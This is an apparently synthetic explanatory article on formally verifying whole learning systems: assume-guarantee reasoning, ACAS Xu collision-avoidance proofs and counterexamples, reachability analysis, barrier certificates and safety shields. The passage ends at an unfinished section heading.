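# Formal verification of the overall behaviour of learning systems

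## What can be proved about a system that learns

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. A computer usually checks the proof. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes.

Systems that learn are harder to verify because their behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote down. Most proofs so far cover a single part of such a system, typically one trained neural network. Someone who relies on an automated car or a self-adjusting autopilot wants to know whether the whole system stays safe, settles into stable behaviour and keeps improving, and how much performance it loses while it is still learning.

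### Specifications, environment models and proof assistants

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have. The output is yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a particular run in which the property fails.

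The *specification* is the precise statement of the property to be proved. For a car, it might be that the car always stays at least 5 m from the nearest object. For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a specification. Specifying a module that distinguishes pedestrians from other objects, for example, would require a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

The *environment model* is the mathematical description of the world that the proof assumes. Engineers who verify device drivers can use a loose model, one that lets the environment do more than it really would, because a property that holds for all the behaviour the model allows also holds for the real behaviour. A loose model doesn't work for city traffic, because if the other cars can do anything at all, some crash is always possible and the verifier reports failures that would never happen. A tighter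 model can exclude those failures, but real traffic may then behave in ways the model also excludes, and the proof doesn't cover them.

A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, that checks every step of a proof, whether a person or a program wrote it. Other tools search for an answer automatically, and users have to trust the method behind them. The two kinds can be combined. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic checker for neural networks and formalises in Isabelle the core of the argument that the checker's method is sound, meaning that any property it reports as proved does hold. A proof assistant cannot check that a model of the environment resembles the world.

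### Why two correct proofs may not combine

A *component property* is a property of one part taken alone, such as the outputs of a network for a given set of inputs. The small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions are a well-known subject for such proofs. The commonest component property is local robustness, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines for a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a small radius $\varepsilon$:

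$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x')=\arg\max f(x) \quad\text{for every } x'$$

A network is locally robust at $x$ if every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same label as $x$. That label may be wrong. For example, a network that labels an image of a stop sign as a tree is locally robust at that image if it also labels every altered version within distance $\varepsilon$ as a tree.

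In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give an example of a single verification problem, which consists of one classifier of handwritten digits, one input image, one radius around that image and a time limit. They still call neural network verification an open problem. Proofs that cover all inputs require much more computation than proofs about the surroundings of chosen inputs. According to Athavale and colleagues, tools for local robustness can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for global robustness could handle about 15 neurons and their own can handle 500.

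A *system-level property* is a property of the whole system as it runs in its environment over time. The system runs in a *closed loop*, which means that its actions change the inputs it receives next. For example, if a car brakes late, the obstacle is closer in the next image.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of property differ. A car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. Its controller brakes fully as soon as the measured distance to an obstacle falls to 26 m. If readings arrive continuously and never err by more than 0.5 m, the true distance when braking starts is at least 25.5 m. The car therefore stops with at least half a metre to spare, which proves that the controller is safe under these assumptions.

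The readings come from a vision network. On 1,000 test images, the network errs by at most 0.3 m, and its developers have proved that small changes to the pixels of any of these images change its distance estimate by at most 0.2 m. So the error is at most 0.5 m near the test images, which is the bound the controller needs. But the controller needs this bound for every image the camera will ever take, and the developers have established it only for images that differ slightly from a test image. In fog, the network might overestimate the distance by 3 m. Braking would then start at 23 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at almost 6 m/s, without contradicting either theorem.

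Engineers have a rule for when such proofs do combine, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write it with triples, where $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ means that any system which contains component $M$ and satisfies assumption $A$ also has property $P$:

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \| M_2, P\rangle}$$

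Let $M_1$ be the controller and the physics of the car, $M_2$ the camera and the network, $A$ the 0.5 m bound, and $P$ the absence of a collision. If the controller is safe given the bound, and the camera and network always meet the bound, then the combined system is safe. In the example, only the first of these two conditions has been proved.

Păsăreanu and colleagues, who study an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway, consider the camera's half of the proof infeasible for a realistic system. The network is too complex, and nobody has a mathematical model of the sensor and all the ways light and weather affect an image. They instead compute the weakest assumption under which the rest of the system is safe, then use it to monitor the network's outputs during operation.

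Other work combines proof with measurement. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", bounds on a vision system that are strong enough to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. Researchers then use recorded data to check whether the vision system stays within those bounds. A full proof from image to behaviour is possible where someone can write down how the images arise. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) does this for benchmark tasks such as CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, but these are far simpler than driving in the rain.

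Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested a system similar to the braking example in a driving simulator, using a standard object detector, YOLO11. They recorded how often the detector noticed a parked car at each distance, turned the frequencies into cautious probability ranges, and used a verifier to compute a range for the chance of a safe stop. When they then ran the system from 50 m away at 20 m/s, it crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The computed range was consistent with the simulation results at every setting they tried, whereas the range from an older method that ignored the uncertainty in the data never was. The verification therefore gave a trustworthy estimate of how unsafe the system was, although the theorem behind it needs an assumption about how much detection rates vary between nearby distances, which they support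 only by experiment.

### Frozen systems and online learning

The network in the braking example is a *frozen system*, meaning that it does not change after training. *Online learning* is learning that continues while the system is in use. A theorem about one set of network weights no longer applies once an update changes them. Engineers can either verify the system again after every update or prove a property that holds for whatever the learning rule produces. The second approach is more ambitious and usually needs stronger assumptions about future data.

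*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) is an early study of whether an agent that has satisfied certain constraints still satisfies them after learning, and whether it can find out quickly enough to be useful. Gordon proposed agents that either make only changes that preserve the constraints or repair themselves afterwards. Speed matters because the time needed to check a joint plan from scratch grows exponentially with the number of agents.

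Properties also differ in what it takes to refute them. A *safety* property means that nothing bad ever happens, so a single finite run can refute it, such as one in which a car touches an obstacle. A *progress* property means that something good eventually happens, such as a robot learning to walk. No finite run can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later. Verification has mostly been about safety, although learning is mostly about progress. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) notes that the quality of learning has received less attention than safety has.

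### Four properties and their formulas

The standard setting for proofs about learning agents is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The main assumption, called the Markov property, is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. This assumption is false if, for example, a car's brakes fade as they heat up but the model's state contains only distance and speed.

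A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. To compare policies over a long run one needs a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

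*Stability* means, roughly, that a system which starts near its target stays near it. Control engineers prove this with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity $V$ that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that never increases as the system runs.

$$V(x_{t+1})\le V(x_t)$$

A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns each state of a system a number that never increases as the system runs. Energy plays this role for a ball rolling in a bowl: friction drains it, so the ball can never climb higher than the point from which it was released. For a controller that halves its error $x$ at each step, $V(x)=x^2$ works because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. If $V$ starts at 4, it never exceeds 4, which proves that the system stays in the region where $V$ is at most 4 without anyone having to trace individual runs. When the controller learns online, $x$ also includes its adjustable parameters.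 The main difficulty is finding a suitable $V$.

*Convergence* means that what the system learns, written here as $\theta_t$, approaches a fixed value as time goes on:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\theta_t=\theta^{*}$$

When learning involves chance, the usual claim is that the learner converges to $\theta^{*}$ with probability one. This claim doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so a learner that behaves erratically for a billion steps and then settles at $\theta^{*}$ satisfies it. It also doesn't show that $\theta^{*}$ is a good place to settle, which requires a separate proof.

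*Regret* is the reward lost compared with a stated alternative. When the alternative is the best single action in hindsight, and $a_t$ is the action that the learner took in round $t$, a regret bound has this form:

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)\;\le\; B(T)$$

The bound is useful if $B(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. Unlike convergence, it gives a number for every finite $T$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that regret can never exceed $T$, and the proven bound is $B(T)=10\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per round. After 50 rounds, the bound is about 71, but regret could not have exceeded 50 anyway. A true bound that excludes nothing is called *vacuous*, and this one is vacuous for the first 100 rounds.

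*Monotone improvement* means that each update leaves the policy at least as good as before:

$$J(\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\pi_k)\quad\text{for every } k$$

The owner of a deployed system might want this property most, since it rules out bad updates. It does not specify how large the improvement must be, and a learner that never changes its policy satisfies it trivially.

None of the four amounts to safety. One fatal crash in a million rounds adds very little to regret unless the reward function penalizes crashes extremely heavily. A policy can also improve on average while getting worse in a rare, dangerous state. Stability comes closest, but a car can be stable while following a planned path that leads into a wall.

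### Where the question was posed

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the paper behind an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures, brought the case for studying whole systems to a wide audience. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. They hoped for AI systems with a similar modular design, in which guarantees about the parts could be combined into guarantees about the whole. They noted that ordinary software is correct relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. Learning theory offered probabilistic guarantees, but mostly for simple settings, and even there a meaningful bound required prohibitive amounts of data.

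Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), compiled by Richard Mallah, said that the verification of whole AI systems "has been underexplored". It said the same of accounting for how a learner will change as new data arrive.

Much of Mallah's short entry is based on the work of Seshia and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2016. They named five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, building proof tools that are fast enough, and designing systems to be correct from the start. Their most influential suggestion for the specification problem was to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component. Nobody can formally define "pedestrian", but it is easy to write down that the car must keep a minimum distance from every object, without mentioning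 a neural network. This mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere, because the proof still has to account for what the network does. Seshia and colleagues conceded that there was not yet a theory for composing guarantees in AI systems, and they expected that design-time proofs for self-driving cars would need help from run-time checks. Later proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" extend the same programme to general-purpose models.

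### Four questions for any such proof

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Anyone who wants to rely on such a theorem needs to know exactly what was proved, about which model, under which assumptions, and how to tell whether those assumptions hold.

A proof may establish a property other than the one people wanted. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again forever, while fully meeting the requirement.

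The model matters even for a single network on a single computer. Many verification algorithms are designed for exact real numbers, but computers round them. Because of this mismatch, Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules in 2026. Under the old tolerances, one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) treats assumptions as the link between a guarantee about a model and a guarantee about a machine. It collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. More than half of the labels assigned to these assumptions concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even in papers that used them. The braking example's guarantee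 fails when its 0.5 m assumption does, but the example at least states that assumption explicitly.

Whether an assumption holds must be tested empirically, and there has been some progress in quantifying the answer. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) verifies a vision-based system in one environment, then uses data from another to estimate the probability that the new environment falls within the range the proof covered. The resulting guarantee consists of the probability that the model still applies and, if it does, a lower bound on the probability of a safe run. Peper, Miao and colleagues have tried the method on a synthetic task and on a toy problem in which a car must rock its way out of a valley. The estimate requires runs from the new environment, and new runs must be collected if the environment changes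 again.

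## Aircraft collision avoidance with neural networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it takes the position and speed of one other aircraft, the intruder, and advises the drone to turn left, turn right or carry on. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is newer than TCAS, the system all large commercial aircraft must carry. An early version of ACAS Xu that used neural networks became one of the most popular test cases for neural network verification. One group of researchers proved properties of the networks alone, and another later analysed the closed loop and found collisions.

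### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process in which sensors measure the state imperfectly. They solved it in advance and stored the resulting advisories in a lookup table. For ACAS Xu the table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

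The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two inputs select one of 45 networks (nine time values times five advisories). The selected network uses the other five inputs to score each possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, a strong left or right turn at 3° per second, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units (300 in total), and all 45 are frozen systems.

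Engineers previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so no finite number of tests can cover them all.

### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that can cover a whole range of inputs at once. It works on networks whose units are ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum $x$ of the values in the previous layer and outputs $\max(0,x)$, so it is either active and passes $x$ on unchanged, or inactive and outputs 0. For any given combination of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which a standard algorithm called simplex can solve. But the 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

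Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. The user asks for a violation of the property, meaning an input in the chosen range for which the network gives a forbidden output. For each unit, the solver stores the incoming sum and the outgoing value as two separate numbers, which may disagree for a while. It then works as follows:

1. It adjusts the numbers until they satisfy all the linear equations and ranges.
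2. If some unit's outgoing value is not $\max(0,x)$, it corrects one of that unit's two numbers. This may break an equation elsewhere, so it returns to step 1.
3. If it has had to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two. In one branch the unit is active, in the other it is inactive, and the solver searches each branch separately.
4. Along the way it narrows the range of every number. A unit whose incoming sum can only be positive must be active, so it needs no split.

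If all the numbers fit together, they describe a violation. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input and two hidden units, which receive $x$ and $-x$. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output equals the input. The solver must determine whether the output can be at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first unit's outgoing value up to 0.5. That unit's incoming sum is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 as well. The equations then require an input of 0.5 and an incoming sum of −0.5 at the second unit. These values satisfy all the constraints, so the answer is yes, and the solver never had to split. On the real networks it did have to split, but after it had done so on about 10% of the units, the narrowed ranges often settled all the others.

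They tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Two of them, in words:

- If the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the advisory is never "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn.

The solver proved the property about an intruder ahead for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours and with 52,080 splits. The property about an intruder on the left applies to a single network and took more than five hours. Another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. The solver also found violations. For example, after a weak left turn and with a large vertical separation, one network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left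 turn, but the solver found an input for which the network advised neither.

At the time this was a large advance. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a test on the collision avoidance networks, while the best general-purpose solver solved three. Researchers still build on Reluplex. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. However, Reluplex computes with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee correct answers.

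### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the closed loop prevents collisions. They make assumptions that favour the system, namely that the sensors are exact, the drone follows every advisory at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They define a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 ft (about 150 m) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which is strictly a "near mid-air collision", and they check for it only once a second. The system should prevent it in every encounter that begins outside the system's range of 60,760 ft (18.5 km), for drone speeds of 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds of up to 1,200 ft/s.

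They combined two techniques. *State quantisation* means rounding the state of the two aircraft to a grid before computing the network's inputs. The coarsest grid rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5°. A network that only receives grid points is in effect a lookup table again, so the verifier can run it on each of them. The verifier doesn't need to reason about individual units, and the size and design of the network hardly matter. However, the resulting proof applies to the system with rounding, not to the original.

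*Backward reachability* means starting from the bad states and computing which earlier states could have led to them:

1. Divide all possible collisions into cells. The coarsest grid gives 1,267,200 cells, each with a particular last advisory.
2. Take one cell. Suppose its last advisory was a strong right turn. The drone then turned at exactly 3° per second while the intruder flew straight, so a linear formula gives the exact set of states one second earlier.
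3. Run the networks at every grid point that this earlier set touches. Keep the points where the output really is a strong right turn and discard the rest, because the drone could not have come from there. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that one, so try all five possibilities.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, one second further back each time.
5. Stop if no states remain, because then no encounter can end in this cell. Stop also if one of them lies outside the system's range, because then there is a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

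If the search runs out of states for every cell, the rounded system is safe. If it finds a path, Bak and Tran run the original system, without rounding, from the path's starting point. If that run has no collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They proved that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

It found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. They describe four:

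- A drone flying at 140 ft/s meets an intruder flying at 1,113 ft/s. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. They pass 309 ft apart.
- An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s. The drone, at 114 ft/s, is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path. Without the system there would have been no collision.
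- A drone flying at 964 ft/s meets an intruder flying at 1,198 ft/s, and they lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. The system keeps advising a right turn during the final seconds. Bak and Tran think that the aircraft would have missed each other if it had stopped.
- The intruder flies at only 390 ft/s. Shortly before the collision, the direction from the drone to the intruder passes through "directly behind", where the number that represents it jumps from −180° to 180°. The advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The jump is probably the cause.

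In three of the four encounters, the intruder flies at about the speed of sound. This is unusual, but the system is supposed to cover such speeds. The last intruder flies at an ordinary speed.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which a proof would succeed. They proved the rounded system safe for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, which few drones reach. The proof used 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the original system had collisions, including the third one above.

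For comparison, the researchers simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the vertical separation was shrinking, only about one batch in 14 contained any. None of the simulated collisions involved a drone faster than 453 ft/s, so simulation would have given the impression that fast drones were safe.

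### Why the network proofs did not exclude the collisions

None of these collisions contradicts what Katz and colleagues proved. Each of their properties is a condition that the scores from a single evaluation of a single network satisfy for every input in some region. A collision results from dozens of successive advisories and the motion of two aircraft between them. The Reluplex queries contain no equations of motion, so they cannot exclude a collision.

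The property about an intruder directly ahead doesn't apply to the first two encounters, because the intruder starts about 63° to one side of the drone's heading in the first and behind the drone in the second. Where the property applies, it only rules out "clear of conflict" and doesn't require the drone to turn early enough. The third encounter involves ten of the 45 networks in succession, whereas Reluplex examined one network at a time.

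Of the proofs that the assume-guarantee rule requires, the braking example lacked the one showing that the network met the controller's assumption. ACAS Xu lacked a different one. Reluplex proved that the networks have certain properties, but nobody had shown that any networks with these properties would keep the aircraft apart. The properties are not enough to ensure this, because a network that advised a strong right turn in every situation would satisfy both of the properties listed earlier, and the drone would fly in circles.

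These networks were an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that any drone in service is unsafe. No system could prevent every collision, because a faster intruder could deliberately chase the drone. The original evaluations therefore measured risk by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. This measure is sensible, but a system can do well on it and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the second encounter.

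Bak and Tran suggest some repairs, such as extending the range of the system or adding an advisory that forbids turning. They also suggest keeping the rounding in the deployed system so that the proof applies to it, although rounding usually makes a controller slightly worse.

### Forward and backward reachability

The same idea works for other frozen controllers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) surveys the available methods. Forward reachability computes all the states that a system can reach from a set of starting states. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the period the computation covers. Backward reachability computes all the states from which the system could reach an unsafe state, and the system is safe if this set contains no starting states.

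The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so most tools enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. A safety proof is still valid if the enclosure is too large, but the excess accumulates from step to step. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45° at each step without growing. An upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the tool keeps turning the latest box and enclosing it in a new one, the box after ten steps is 32 times as wide as the true set and probably overlaps something unsafe. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. More precise shapes reduce it but take longer to compute.

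Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine forward and backward analysis in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. One of their test systems is a simple car that has to reach a goal within 50 time steps while avoiding an unsafe region. They compute 47 steps forward from the start and 3 steps backward from the end. The car is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe region and the last one contains no state from which the car *might* enter it during the remaining steps. To prove that the car reaches the goal, they need every state in the last forward set to be one from which the car *must* get there, whatever the disturbances. This backward set has to be an underestimate rather than an overestimate, which makes it harder to compute.

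For the car with the largest network, a single run of forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds and proved both that the car reaches the goal and that it avoids the unsafe region. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove the first property and 409 seconds to prove the second, so it was more than seven times as fast for either one and a little under four times as fast for both. On TORA, an easier problem involving a cart with an actuator, forward analysis took only two or three seconds and FABRIC was slower. On a model of an aircraft's orientation, FABRIC was about 1.7 times as fast for the unsafe region but slower for the goal.

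The guarantees are also narrow. Forward analysis of the aircraft model took up to two hours and covered ten time steps. The car's starting positions fill a square 0.05 units wide in an area 24 units wide. Covering the whole area would require repeating the proof for a great many such squares or finding a way to handle much larger ones.

### A barrier certificate worked by hand

A *certificate* is a function whose properties prove something about every future step, although one only has to check a single step. Lyapunov functions are certificates of stability. For safety, the usual certificate is a *barrier function* $B$, which must satisfy three conditions:

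- $B$ is negative in every starting state.
- $B$ is zero or positive in every unsafe state.
- If $B$ is negative now, it is still negative after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

It follows by induction that the system never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind, and a neural network steers it. Let $p$ be the car's distance from the middle of the road, $v$ its sideways velocity, $w$ the wind speed and $s$ the sensor's reading of $p$. The car is off the road if $|p|\ge 3$. A dash marks the value one step later:

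$$w'=w+g,\qquad p'=p+v+w',\qquad s'=p'+e',\qquad v'=v+c(s',s)$$

The environment model allows the wind to change by at most 1 per step, so $|g|\le 1$, and the sensor to err by at most 0.25, so $|e|\le 0.25$. The network's output is $c$. A solver for neural networks has to prove one component property: as long as both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

$$c(s',s)=-2s'+s+d\quad\text{with } |d|<1.25$$

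Here $d$ is the amount by which the network may deviate from an ideal steering rule.

Now let $q=p+v+w$. This is where the car will be after the next step if the wind stays the same. The following barrier function works:

$$B=\max(|q|-2,\;|p|-3)$$

A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air and with a sensor reading of zero, has $q=0$ and $p=0$, so $B=-2$. If the car is off the road, $|p|-3$ is at least zero, and so is $B$. Only the third condition remains to be checked.

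Suppose $B$ is negative, so that $|q|<2$ and $|p|<3$. The next position is $p'=q+g$, which is less than $2+1=3$ in size, so the car is still on the road. Both sensor readings are therefore within 3.25, and the component property applies. Since $v+w'=p'-p$, the new value of $q$ is

$$q'=p'+v'+w'=2p'-p+c(s',s)=-2e'+e+d$$

The positions cancel, and the remainder is less than $0.5+0.25+1.25=2$ in size, so $B$ is still negative and the car never leaves the road.

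If the sensor can err by 0.5 instead, the proof fails in two places. A reading can now reach 3.5, where the solver has proved nothing about the network. Even if the network behaved just as well there, $|q'|$ could approach 2.75, and a change in the wind could then push the car off the road. A more basic weakness is that the model lets the wind speed rise by 1 at every step forever. The car then stays on the road only because its sideways velocity can also grow without limit, which is impossible for a real car.

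If large gusts were rare but possible, no barrier function could exclude an accident, and the best one could hope for would be a bound on its probability. For random systems, the corresponding certificate is a *supermartingale*, a function $V\ge0$ that does not increase on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t]\le V(x_t)$$

By Ville's inequality, the probability that $V$ ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most $V(x_0)/\lambda$. Suppose that at each step a controller's error either halves or grows by 40%, with equal probability. On average the error is multiplied by 0.95, so it can serve as $V$. If it starts at 1 and the system is unsafe whenever the error is 100 or more, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 1%.

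Finding a certificate for a realistic system is much harder than checking one. According to Manganaris and colleagues, researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate. Training only tests the conditions on a sample of trajectories, so the resulting certificate may not be valid. Some methods therefore pass the trained network to a solver, which either confirms that the conditions hold everywhere or finds a state where they fail.

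### A drug-dosing device with no time limit

Daggitt and colleagues also proved the safety of a more realistic system, a simulated device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. They proved that if the concentration starts between zero and a safe limit, it stays in that range however many doses the device gives.

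The model of the body is a standard equation for the concentration at time $t$ after a dose $D$:

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

$k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and $V_d$ is the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The network's one component property is that the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause on its own must not exceed the limit. With the values in the generated proof file ($k_a=4.5$, $k_e=3.5$, $V_d=10$ and a limit of 30), a dose of $D$ units adds at most about $0.0415D$. If the concentration is 20, the network may therefore give at most about 240 units.

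The rest of the proof is an induction over the doses. The device gives each dose only after the previous one has peaked, so what remains of the earlier doses can only decline. The new dose adds no more than its own peak. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

Daggitt and colleagues checked this argument in Rocq, in about 1,200 lines, and believe it is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. An outside solver, Marabou, rather than Rocq, verified the component property for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the Rocq proof takes the result as an axiom. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore has to trust Marabou and the software that translates the property between the two programs. Marabou handles strict inequalities imperfectly, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the property slightly. When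 the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the version in the proof file requires only that the dose be below 0.001 units. At the limit itself, this would allow an overshoot of about 0.00004, which is medically irrelevant but makes the property slightly weaker than the theorem requires.

The environment model matters more. It treats the body as a single container of blood with exactly known constants, and it assumes the device measures concentration without error. Real patients differ, and those with failing kidneys eliminate vancomycin more slowly than the model predicts. The theorem also sets no useful minimum dose, so a device that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

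Because the proof is split in this way, the Rocq part holds for any network with the required property. If the developers retrain the network, they only have to run Marabou again. For ACAS Xu, by contrast, a new set of networks would require a new search of the closed loop.

The three approaches currently handle systems of roughly these sizes:

| Work | System | Variables | Hidden units | Time covered |
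|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | Two aircraft | 5 on the grid, plus vertical timing | 45 networks of 300 | Unlimited, for the rounded system |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Cart, car, aircraft orientation | 4 to 6 | 96 to 1,000 | 10 to 50 steps |
| Daggitt and colleagues | Drug dosing | 5 network inputs | 192 | Unlimited |

Many robots now use far larger networks, including transformers, the architecture behind language models. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have only begun to extend reachability analysis to them, and that many verification tools are still designed for fairly shallow networks with simple units such as ReLUs.

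## Safety shields around a learning agent

Engineers can put a small program called a *shield* between the learner and the machine it controls. The shield checks each action the learner proposes against a model of the environment. It passes the action on if it is safe according to the model, and otherwise substitutes one that is. The proof can then leave out the learner's network, so the network's size matters less.

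The safety proof for a shielded agent involves only the shield and the environment model, so it holds for a learner of any size, however bad its policy, even as the learner changes. Shields can therefore protect online learning, including the early stage when the learner acts almost at random.

### The braking condition

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. The same condition works for a car approaching an obstacle. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the car's speed. Every $T$ seconds the learner chooses between braking at rate $B$ and accelerating at rate $A$. The shield always allows braking, but it allows acceleration only if

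$$d\;\ge\; vT+\frac{AT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during one cycle of acceleration. The last is the distance it then needs to stop.

At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 s and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s². In one cycle it covers 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s, and it then needs another 40.80 m to stop. The condition therefore requires about 42.8 m. With 43 m left, the learner may still accelerate, but with 42 m left, the shield makes the car brake.

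The proof is an induction, like the one for the barrier function in the steering example. It shows that, however the learner chooses its actions, $d\ge v^2/2B$ at all times, so the car always has room to stop. While the car brakes, $d$ and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the inequality stays true. If the car accelerates, the shield's condition ensures that the inequality still holds at the end of the cycle.

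On a wet road the same car may brake at only 4 m/s². The theorem is still true, because it is about a car that brakes at 5 m/s². But if the learner accelerates at the last permitted moment, the shield starts braking at 20.2 m/s with 40.8 m left. The car needs 51 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

### Shields from temporal logic

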